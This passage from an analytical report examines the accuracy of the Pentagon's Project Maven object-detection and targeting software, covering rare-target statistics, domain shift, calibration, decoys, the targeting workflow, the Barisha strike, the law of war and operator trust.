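Merging the classes made the task easier, because the models didn't have to distinguish tanks from vans. The test was also harder in one way, since it required a close fit and a box around a tank's hull could fail for leaving out the gun barrel. The researchers doubt that this would matter to a soldier. All the air footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, partly in snow, so nobody can separate the effect of viewing angle from that of location. The air footage consists of 654 frames from 13 videos, and many of the frames presumably show the same vehicles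 moments apart.

Liezenga and colleagues also say that what counts as reasonable performance in an operation is an open question. A small unit might learn more from a test like Clark's (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described in *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*. Clark ran recognition software for small drones in a simulator and then in the field, measuring both its accuracy and the distance at which it detected objects. A team that knows the range at which its software stops detecting people can plan around that limit, which it could not do with an AP score.

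### What the published Maven figures measured

No public test of Project Maven's software is nearly this detailed. The figures for Maven come from officials' remarks and from reporters, especially Katrina Manson, who discussed her findings with The Wire China. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report, and the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives numbers that probably come from the same reporting.

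| Setting | Figure | What it probably measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment, December 2017 | About 60% correct after a few days, about 80% after just over a week | Share of correct labels, on video from one place | Government Executive |
| Early use by special operations forces | More than half of detections wrong | Precision, below 50% | Kraus |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | "Accuracy", undefined | The Wire China |
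| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | "Detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Share of objects correctly identified, possibly recall | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | About 60% in good weather, 30% in snow | As above, for one class | Brennan Center |

The rows for Maven's 80% accuracy in 2017 and 60% in 2024 don't show a decline, because the classes, sensors and terrain changed, and probably the definition of accuracy did too. Engineers reached 80% by quickly revising the detector to suit the video from one small drone. That is good evidence that engineers can tune a detector to a place quickly, but very weak evidence of how well it will work in the next place.

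An algorithm with low precision can still be useful. Kraus writes that during one live raid in the early period, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. A team that wants every possible warning may accept several false boxes for one such detection.

The comparison with human analysts is the hardest row to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's testers struggled for a long time because they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that the comparison was unfair because software could search areas that no team of people could cover and pass what it found to a person for checking. The 84% came from analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so a comparison was eventually made, but the summary omits how long the analysts had, what images they saw and how many false reports each side made.

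If both figures are recall, and if the analysts and the software miss objects independently, using both would reduce the share of objects missed from the analysts' 16% to 6.4%, because the software would miss 40% of the objects the analysts missed. In practice, some objects, such as a truck under a net, are hard for both, so together they would find less than 94% of the objects.

There seems to be no newer official accuracy figure in public. The closest thing to a progress report is a speech Whitworth gave while he was running NGA, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). He said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models produced their results, and that the delay had fallen by 80%. Faster results help a commander chasing a moving launcher, but speed alone does not reduce the models' errors. He also announced that NGA had accredited two models under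 a new scheme, one of them in use in Maven, but did not say what score they had needed.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page describing its programmes, lists among Maven's achievements "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance. The wording leaves open whether the models have reached that level, and the page gives no numbers. Kraus reports that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with a former Pentagon adviser, Manson complained that without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't, the public cannot judge whether the military is moving too fast.

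Some people close to the field think accuracy is no longer the obstacle. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that promotes the use of AI in national security, calls the technology mature and blames slow adoption. Its claim covers spotting changes against a known baseline and following objects over time, which are both easier than naming an unfamiliar vehicle in a new country. Software that spots changes at an airfield, for example, has to flag a new object but doesn't have to identify it. SCSP may well be right about these two functions, but the published Maven figures are too old for anyone outside the programme to confirm or refute the claim.

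### When the target is rare

A detector with good precision and recall on a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because its targets can be much rarer there than in benchmark images. The STORE footage has about three annotated people or vehicles per frame because the project put them there. A drone over a town may film traffic all day without passing a rocket launcher.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone's camera and 20 of them are the type that the analysts want. The detector flags 90% of the 20. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, which sounds like a small error rate. The results are:

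- correct alerts: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alerts: 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200
- precision: 18 / 218 ≈ 8%

About eleven in twelve alerts are wrong. On a test set with 5,000 vehicles of each kind, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of about 98%, only because the mix of vehicles is different. Precision in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless the objects sought are equally rare in both.

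Raising recall barely helps, because precision would be only about 9% even if the detector found all 20 vehicles. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 2% to below 0.2% before half the alerts were right. Raising the detector's threshold is a partial fix. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.2% of ordinary vehicles and recall to 60%, analysts would get about 32 alerts, 12 of them right, and would miss eight of the vehicles they wanted.

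The example also shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of a detector's performance. The original detector classifies 9,798 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 98%. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.8%.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on how the alerts are used. It is excellent for searching, because an analyst looks at 218 vehicles instead of 10,000 and finds 18 of the 20 being sought. But if the alerts were used as a list of things to attack, 200 of the 218 vehicles attacked would be the wrong ones. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, similarly says that algorithms can beat people at finding patterns at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy", and that they help to sort large amounts of data where the thing sought has a definable signature. Whitworth said that NGA's software produced millions of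 detections a day. At 95% precision, 50,000 of every million would be wrong.

A second check can greatly improve precision if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose another sensor examines the 218 alerts and has the same error rates. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alerts and only 4 of the 200 false ones, raising precision to 80%. But if it were another camera at a similar angle, it might mislabel the same sheds and farm trailers as the first detector. If it passed half of the false alerts, precision would reach only 14%. Successive frames of one video are an extreme case, because thirty boxes on the same trailer within a second provide little more evidence than one.

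Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always wanted several overlapping sources before he trusted an identification. He also said his agency's task is harder than matching faces at airports, where the traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture. In a satellite image, the object NGA is looking for fills about 0.02%, and its owner is usually trying to hide it. In a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, that would be a patch of about nine by nine pixels.

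Rarity also makes recall very hard to measure in the field. An analyst can estimate precision by checking 100 random alerts, but estimating recall requires finding the objects that the software missed. In the example, those are two vehicles among 9,782 that raised no alert. A supervisor who checked 500 of the 9,782 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding neither. Because missed vehicles do not appear in the alert log, a unit could use such software for months and learn roughly how often it raises false alarms but very little about how often it misses vehicles.

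### New terrain, weather and viewing angles

The error rates in that example were fixed, but real error rates rise when the software processes images unlike those it was trained on, a difference engineers call domain shift.

A detector learns whatever visual cues reduce the loss on its training images, and these may not be the cues a person would choose. In desert footage, a dark rectangle with a hard shadow on pale ground is very often a vehicle, so a detector trained on that footage can score well by relying heavily on the contrast, without learning other cues. If the same vehicle is on a wet road in a forest, or under ten centimetres of snow, the contrast disappears or reverses, and the parts a person would look for, such as wheels and a windscreen, may be too small to help.

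Maven's developers trained its first algorithms on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the first deployment site looked different. Shanahan told Government Executive that it had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He considered the first five days of any deployment essential for adjusting the software.

The algorithms struggled more when they were later moved to other regions. In the Philippines the background was largely green and the objects were different, and according to Manson the algorithms that had worked in the desert could hardly recognise anything. In Ukraine they failed on tanks and on objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret in an explosion, so analysts could not use them to tell whether a strike had worked.

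Manson describes how the US team tried to fix the problem by collecting new satellite images, including many of the long column of Russian armour on the road to Kyiv, and having its contractors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The scores began to recover, though she gives no final figure. The column helped because it supplied many examples of real Russian vehicles in the open, in the right season. An enemy who dispersed and hid its forces from the first day would provide far fewer. Manson concludes that software not adapted to the terrain or to the enemy's weapons is a serious problem in the opening days of a war, when commanders would most want the speed it offers.

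To prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, US forces began collecting many images of Chinese ships in 2023. The resulting software recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can break the tracking, and more ship photographs will not fix this unless some were taken through a wet lens.

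*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article by the news site Defense One, explains why armed forces can't simply copy the car industry. When a driverless car's software does badly in rain, its developers send cars out in the rain to collect more pictures. They can easily get pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get, and those that exist tend to come from one kind of sensor and one point of view.

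The STORE results show that what a model learns can be specific to the viewpoint. Further training on drone images raised every model's score from the air but lowered its score from the ground. YOLO11's ground score fell from 26.7% to 10.6%, even though the cars in VisDrone are the same kind of object as the cars in its earlier training photographs. The drone training had partly overwritten what the model had learned about how objects look from the side.

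Poor annotation adds to the errors. According to Manson, Maven's managers first asked volunteers from the armed services to label the video, but the volunteers' work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, to varying degrees. Retraining for a new country means labelling in a hurry, so these problems are likely to return.

Faster retraining would reduce the damage by shortening the period of bad labels. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that, if it works as he says, lets units in the field build a model for their own needs in "hours or days, instead of months". But someone still has to notice that the labels are bad, and the obvious warning sign, a drop in the detector's confidence scores, may not appear.

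### Wrong labels with high confidence

The best-known example is an Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described to Defense One. Air Force Times dates it to 2021. An experimental target recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but he was more worried that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

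There is good evidence that Simpson told this story, but much weaker evidence for the result he described. He didn't say how many trials were run. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show that the angle was to blame. His remark about confidence could mean that the scores averaged 0.9, or that nine labels in ten had a high score. Air Force Times writes that the software scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One's account describes a test. Still, the pattern is common in machine learning, and Simpson's explanation that his people had supplied the wrong training data is plausible.

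A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 90% of the detections with a score near 0.9 are correct. To check this, engineers sort detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that proved right. They can then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of detections in the group × gap between average score and precision)

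Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes. Sixty have scores near 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are right, a gap of 20 points. The other forty have scores near 0.6, and 22 of them (55%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points. If Simpson's 90% was an average score, the gap for the Air Force program was about 65 points.

Overconfidence is partly a by-product of training. The class loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. After a hundred passes through the same images, a model gets most of them right, and raising its scores on those images is an easy way to lower the loss further. This raises the scores without making the model better on new images. The score also reflects only whether a shape looks more like one class than like the other things in the training set, not how familiar the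 shape is, and a missile transporter seen from an unfamiliar angle may look a lot like the wrong class.

Engineers can correct the scores afterwards. A common method converts each score p into its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), divides that by a constant, and converts the result back. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, and dividing by 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 0.75. They choose the constant that makes the scores best match how often the detections are correct on a set of images held back from training. The order of the detections stays the same, so AP doesn't change. A high AP is therefore no evidence that the scores are accurate probabilities.

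This correction has the same weakness as the detector. A constant calculated from held-back images of deserts is right for deserts, but in the snow the analyst would need a new set of labelled local images, which is not available at the start.

Overconfidence of this kind also makes the simplest safeguard, a score threshold, ineffective. Raising the threshold lowers the proportion of false alerts only if they tend to score lower than correct ones. If wrong labels score 0.9 as often as right ones, a stricter threshold shortens the list but leaves the proportion of errors unchanged. Checking a random sample of alerts by hand is a better way to estimate precision. An analyst who checked 100 alerts and found 25 correct could be fairly sure that precision was between 17% and 34%, regardless of the scores.

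### Camouflage, decoys and altered surfaces

Domain shift can occur naturally, as with snow, but an opponent who knows that software is analyzing the video can also create it on purpose. Defense One's article presented Simpson's test as a reminder that such software is vulnerable to spoofed data.

Camouflage is the oldest way to hide a vehicle. Nets and branches break up its outline, which is most of the visible detail when the vehicle covers only about a hundred pixels. They also push detection scores below the threshold, so the analyst sees no label at all. Training on camouflaged vehicles helps, but a detector that has learned to report slightly irregular foliage as a tank will also do so when the foliage hides nothing.

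Decoys lower a detector's precision. Armies have long used inflatable or wooden copies of tanks and launchers. Suppose an army places 60 good copies among the 20 vehicles being sought, and the detector flags 90% of both. It would flag 18 real vehicles and 54 copies, so only one alert in four would be right, even if it never mistook ordinary traffic for a target. Better training can't solve this when the copy and the original look the same at the camera's resolution. The analyst needs other evidence, such as engine heat, radar returns, tracks in the mud, or whether the object has moved since last week.

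In a newer method, an attacker uses the mathematics of training to adjust the picture instead of the weights, raising the loss rather than lowering it. The resulting changes, called an adversarial pattern, may look like meaningless blotches to a person but can make a detector miss an object or give it the wrong class. Researchers have printed such patterns and used them to fool detectors in the physical world.

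To fool a drone's detector, the attacker needs the model itself or a similar one to work on. Military models are secret, although many probably start from the same public ones. The pattern also has to work across changing angles, light and video compression, and the camera has to be able to resolve it. In the earlier example of a drone at 5,000 metres, each pixel covered 25 centimetres of ground, so blotches 5 centimetres across would blur into an even tone, and a net would work much better. At 100 metres the same camera would resolve details of half a centimetre, and the pattern would show clearly in the image.

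## How a labelled object becomes a proposed target

An incorrect detection does harm only when someone acts on it, and the Maven Smart System has made acting on detections much easier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system in March 2026. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes him as saying that the process used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. One program now covers every step from the detection to the order to fire.

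### One detection, step by step

The military keeps the exact procedures secret. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieces them together from official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, adds what her team saw and heard while studying the 18th Airborne Corps, though she deliberately left out operational details.

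Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher. The detector labels the launcher, and the system draws a yellow box around it. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, as Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024. People decide which detectors run, and Probasco found that soldiers switched some off when they noticed accuracy dropping.

An analyst then looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, which is probably true for a launcher in the open. But the check confirms only the object's class, not whose launcher it is or whether it still works.

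Next, the system shows the detection on a map with other information the military has about the area. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. These can include radar, intercepted signals and documents. Software can match the information by place and time, but a person has to judge whether it concerns the same object. An intercepted phone call from the farm, for example, might be about the launcher or the harvest. Two entries on the map may also come from a single observation, for example if a unit wrote its report after watching the drone video that produced the detection.

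The map can also display the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals, schools and mosques that people have compiled in advance. The software could show that the barn is 40 metres from a listed clinic, but it would miss a clinic that nobody has added or one that moved in last month. The list also covers only fixed places, so it can't identify a civilian vehicle on the road.

If the analyst wants to take the detection further, they can move it into what Stanley called a "targeting workflow", which took three mouse clicks in his demonstration ("left click, right click, left click"). The launcher then becomes a proposed target and joins a queue, where operators can approve or reject each entry and rank the entries by priority. Software can do the ranking, but only after someone has decided which types of target currently matter most, such as launchers over trucks.

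A recommendation program then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the launcher, comparing their distance, fuel and how soon they could strike. A person picks one. The program plays no part in deciding whether to hit the launcher.

The software forwards the request up the chain of command and tracks it. Probasco lists narrowing the candidates to "lawful valid targets" as a separate job in the corps's exercises. Staff make the usual legal and civilian-harm checks before the commander decides. If the commander approves, the system can send the order directly to the firing unit's computers, so nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one old source of error.

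After the strike, a drone or satellite photographs the barn again, analysts judge the damage, and the system stores their assessment. Maven's detectors had trouble with wrecked tanks in Ukraine, so software may help least at this stage.

In this account, a person acts at every stage between the detector's box and the strike, but each relies largely on what the previous stage passed on. The commander may see the entry "rocket launcher, confirmed" without learning that the detector's confidence score was 0.55 or that the analyst hesitated.

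### Where language models come in

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, were added to the system after November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. They are used mainly between the labelling of an object and the choice of weapon. Users can ask about the battlefield in ordinary English. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and that they help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and draw up possible courses of action. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, a model used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. The Washington Post reported the same month that Maven, with Claude, had suggested and prioritised targets in the campaign against Iran.

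Language models make the reviewer's job harder. An analyst can quickly compare a box with the image underneath it. But to check a language model's summary that launchers have gathered near a village every night this week, the analyst has to go back through all the detections behind it. If the detector mislabels the same shed as a launcher every night, the repeated error looks like a regular pattern of activity, so the summary may be more convincing than any single box.

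The Pentagon is now replacing Claude. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove its models from their work for the department. Anthropic went to court. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October 2026 that Maven was using models from xAI and OpenAI, as well as models whose weights anyone can download.

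### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

NGA produces some of its intelligence reports without an analyst. In June 2025 Breaking Defense quoted Whitworth, then the agency's director, on reports that software both produces and sends out. They follow a standard template and carry a notice that the content "has not been touched by human hands" and is "100 percent machine-generated". Whitworth suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a notice, and that the reports were circulating at the highest levels of government.

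The notice describes how NGA made the product. It doesn't mean that a strike can follow without human approval. Nobody has confirmed the labels before the product arrives, though a commander who receives it can still ask an analyst to check it. How much the lack of prior review matters depends on the content. An automatic count of aircraft at a well-known airfield is easy to check and correct, but a claim that a particular building is an enemy headquarters would not be.

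In September 2025 Politico reported that Whitworth planned for Maven to begin sending machine-generated intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026, using language models. Three months earlier, though, he had described machine-generated products as already in use. Perhaps the earlier products were simpler and the new ones were to add written analysis. It is unclear whether NGA met the June date. Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp, told a House committee in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026) that analysts use Maven's detections to triage images and get intelligence out quickly. That is the older arrangement, in which a person uses the software's output to produce the report.

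### How much faster targeting has become

Officials promote the system mostly for its speed. In the 18th Airborne Corps's first live-fire exercise with Maven, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Defense News reported in 2024 that the time had fallen to under a minute.

The best-known comparison comes from Probasco, who wrote that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials and the manufacturer have since repeated the claim. Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps could "match and even exceed" the older cell, and Palantir cited the numbers on an earnings call, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*. But Probasco does not define "performance", and the corps achieved it in exercises, where choosing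 the wrong target kills nobody, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

One officer's estimate implies a much smaller gain. Manson reported in 2024 that a senior targeting officer thought he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. If everyone's work sped up by that ratio, 20 people could do the work of about 53. The rest of the saving would have to come from jobs that had disappeared.

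Less time spent collecting data could explain part of the gap between the 20 people in the exercises and the 2,000 staff in 2003. Cukor said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software took over all the collecting, each person could do about 33 times as much analysis, so 20 people could do the work of roughly 670. Even on this generous assumption, that is only a third of the 2,000. Some of the 2003 staff may have had duties that the exercises left out.

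The meaning of the figure 1,000 an hour has changed as it has been repeated. Probasco wrote in August 2024 that Army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting the targets they dismissed as well as those they chose. In May 2025 Whitworth still called this a vision that the Army was trying to meet, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). But Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, published during the war with Iran, reports that the system can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would be one every 3.6 seconds. Software can nominate targets much faster than people can decide on them, so this could be true even if no unit had come close to the Army's goal.

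CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Staff had probably prepared many of those targets before the war began, so the number may reflect how fast the forces could carry out a plan more than how fast anyone made decisions. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that object recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had then made it five times faster again.

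None of these figures comes with an error rate. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but cites no test of this. A useful test would have one group use the old method and another use the new one on the same scenes, then count the wrong targets each group approved and the hours it took.

### What a label leaves out

Sandboxx also credits Maven with telling friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart. Software can often recognise friendly forces because many transmit their own positions, and it can recognise some enemy equipment by its shape. But civilians have no characteristic shape. From the air, a fighter in ordinary clothes and a farm worker may appear as the same few pixels, and the label "vehicle" gives no information about the people inside.

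The law depends heavily on what the label omits. Its basic rule, called distinction, allows armed forces to attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out a test for objects with two parts, both of which must hold:

- The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
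- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For an enemy tank, a correct label is strong evidence that the first part is met, since a tank is military by nature. A pickup truck usually qualifies only through its use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A truck carrying mortar shells to a firing position may be a military objective, but it isn't one if its owner is taking vegetables to market in it the next day, although the detector would return the same label with much the same score on both days. Even a tank can fail the second part, for example if its crew abandoned it months ago and nobody can repair it.

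People need a separate assessment. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In wars against armed groups, many governments also treat the groups' fighting members as lawful targets at other times, and lawyers disagree about who counts as a fighting member. Even if a vehicle is a lawful target, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to any civilians in or near it against the military advantage. Someone therefore has to estimate how many people are inside and who they are.

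The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. In case of doubt, an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is similarly presumed not to be in military use. The treaty does not express the necessary level of doubt as a percentage. A detector's confidence score cannot supply that threshold, because a score of 0.95 for "vehicle" expresses confidence about the object's shape and does not indicate who is driving it.

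The United States has never ratified the Protocol. It accepts the two-part test for objects, but for years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law, which binds all states, contained a presumption of civilian status, although the manual did forbid attacks based on mere speculation. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

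### The van at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how a correct label can contribute to an attack on people who may well have been civilians. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special operations troops raided the house near the village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, was hiding. A few hundred metres away, three men were driving in a van.

The American public broadcaster NPR (2019) first reported relatives' account of what happened. At the time, the military would not say whether its helicopters had attacked the van. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official, examined photographs of the shrapnel and concluded that it could only have come from a type of rocket that US helicopters fire.

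NPR sued the Pentagon and obtained a redacted copy of its confidential 2020 report on the strike. According to the report, at 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought other people moments before. The van turned towards al-Baghdadi's house, with American troops 344 metres ahead of it, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then struck the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react. The men fled the van, and US forces fired at them again.

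Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right hand. He told NPR that all three worked at an olive press, that his friends were driving him home, and that they did not know about the raid. Troops had fired two volleys near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but he said the men saw no such warning.

Maven's role became public only in 2026. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, that most of the surveillance was directed at the house and that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. NPR's articles on the Pentagon report do not mention software, and describe troops seeing the van themselves. Both accounts could be right if the software's alert made somebody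 look. But the claim about Maven appears to rest on one book, and the military has not released records that would confirm it.

If the claim is true, the software did what its designers wanted by finding a real vehicle that people had overlooked. In a test, the detection would have improved both precision and recall.

The troops then judged who was in the van and what its occupants wanted by how it moved. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". US rules of engagement allow troops to defend themselves against hostile intent without establishing that someone belongs to an enemy force. The troops' fear was understandable, because a vehicle approaching in the dark during such a raid might have been carrying a bomb. But failing to stop is evidence of hostile intent only if the driver had time to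 stop.

An early detection could even have helped the three men. At 15 miles an hour, a van takes about 25 seconds to drive 165 metres. That was enough time to fire a warning shot much further ahead of the van, but according to the Pentagon's own timeline, nobody fired one that far ahead.

The US military has denied harming civilians. In 2020 it described the men as enemy combatants, and Central Command said its use of force was necessary and proportionate, and became lethal only after the men ignored warnings. In 2023 the military told NPR that it had not opened a formal investigation because it considered the allegations "not credible".

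The evidence that the men were combatants is thin. In 2019 a defence official said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on US helicopters, but another official wrote in a 2020 email that nobody had fired from it. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon could not establish in its report what had exploded. One analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were "unlawful enemy belligerents". Central Command later found no record that anyone had produced the annex.

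The evidence that the three men were civilians is better, though not conclusive. It consists of Barakat's testimony, the relatives' accounts, and receipts showing that he had been taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts support what he says about his work, but they can't prove what the men were doing that night. The Pentagon questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful but apparently never contacted Barakat.

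Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Defense Department, told NPR that the Pentagon's analysis considered whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. The troops could have acted reasonably and still killed two farm workers. Under the Protocol's rule on doubt, the lack of evidence against the men would count in their favour, but the American manual in force in 2019 contained no such presumption.

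In 2024 Central Command told NPR that it was close to finishing a second review, which would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

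## Why analysts and commanders come to trust the system

Trust is a belief about how well a system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. One often occurs without the other. An analyst who thinks a detector is often wrong may still act on a label because there is no time to check it. Another may trust the detector but not use it because the network is down.

Definitions of trust don't always separate the belief that a system is reliable from the decision to use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one believes it will reliably perform as expected. Lushenko concedes that trust in this sense may amount to over-reliance.

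Trust is well calibrated when it matches how well the system performs a given task in given conditions. According to figures reported in 2024, Maven recognised about 60 percent of tanks in good weather and 30 percent in snow. An analyst who expects 60 percent in all weather therefore trusts the system too much when it snows.

How much to rely on the software also depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a detector can be good enough for searching but not for choosing what to attack.

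### From Somalia to Ukraine

Maven's first users did not trust or rely on the software. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because someone on the team knew a commander there.

The software assessed each video frame separately, so the box around an object flickered as the detector found the object in one frame and lost it in the next. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in 90 percent of frames misses it in three frames a second. The software also marked far too many things. The analysts found the software distracting and soon stopped using it. It "may as well have been in a closet", Manson writes in a passage that Kraus quotes.

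The team then sent a contractor who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts, in effect as free labour. The contractor persuaded them to try the software again and helped adjust it. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

Trust in Maven began to grow after a live raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Until then, even the person responsible for promoting Maven to users had thought it would never work. Manson told Hendrix that the raid began to change the minds of such sceptics, but that the software was "still extremely shonky for years after that".

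The war in Ukraine led many more people to trust the system. By May 2022, after some early technical problems, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, according to Kraus. These often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" because it might have implied that the United States had entered the war. They passed on 70 points on some days and 267 on the record day, an average of one every five and a half minutes. These counts don't measure how many of the points were correct.

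Manson told Hendrix that Maven still wasn't good enough at that stage, but that its supporters could now argue inside the government that the Maven Smart System was very helpful. Both could be true because the platform does much more than detect objects. Probasco notes that without it, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images. An officer who values those images may come to trust all of Maven, including its object detector, which misses most tanks in snow.

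Kraus writes that in 2022 "a pointed skeptic of Maven" took over the agency that had absorbed much of the programme, and was "fully sold" within a few years. He doesn't name the person, but the description fits Whitworth, who became NGA's director that June. According to NGA, Whitworth later said that "real-world combat commanders" were using Maven. BENS's *Vice Admiral Frank D. “Trey” Whitworth, USN (Ret.)*, a promotional biography, credits him with spreading it to every service and combatant command.

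Whitworth's change of mind is weaker evidence that the product had improved than a sceptic's would normally be, because he had also become responsible for the programme, and agency heads seldom criticise their own programmes in public.

### Memorable successes and invisible errors

Finding the person in the bushes was good evidence that the software could notice something people had missed, but much weaker evidence of how often it would, since software that marks nearly everything will sometimes mark a hidden person. People are more likely to remember and retell that success than a wrong box, because a wrong box takes a second to dismiss, while finding someone lying in wait could save a soldier's life. The episode was a good reason to run the software alongside human screeners, who still could not assume that bushes without a box were empty.

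People also remember human mistakes. A key member of the Maven team witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011. Fourteen years later he told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human", according to Kraus. His comparison was untested, because nobody had tried an algorithm in the same situation.

The software's own mistakes are often much harder to see. Suppose there are 100 rocket launchers in an area. The detector finds 60 and also puts boxes on 20 other objects. Analysts reject 15 of these false boxes but accept the other five, so forces attack 65 places. Staff later learn that one of the 65 was a farm building. Their records show 65 attacks and one mistake, a success rate of over 98 percent. In fact, five attacks hit the wrong thing, and the records don't include the 40 launchers that the detector missed.

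Some of the 40 may turn up later, for example when they fire. Even then, nobody will learn that the detector missed them unless someone checks whether they were visible in the earlier video.

False boxes are the one kind of error that analysts see constantly, which helps explain why the software made such a bad first impression in Somalia. If developers raise the threshold, fewer false boxes appear and users are likely to trust the software more, but it also misses more objects, which users have no way of noticing.

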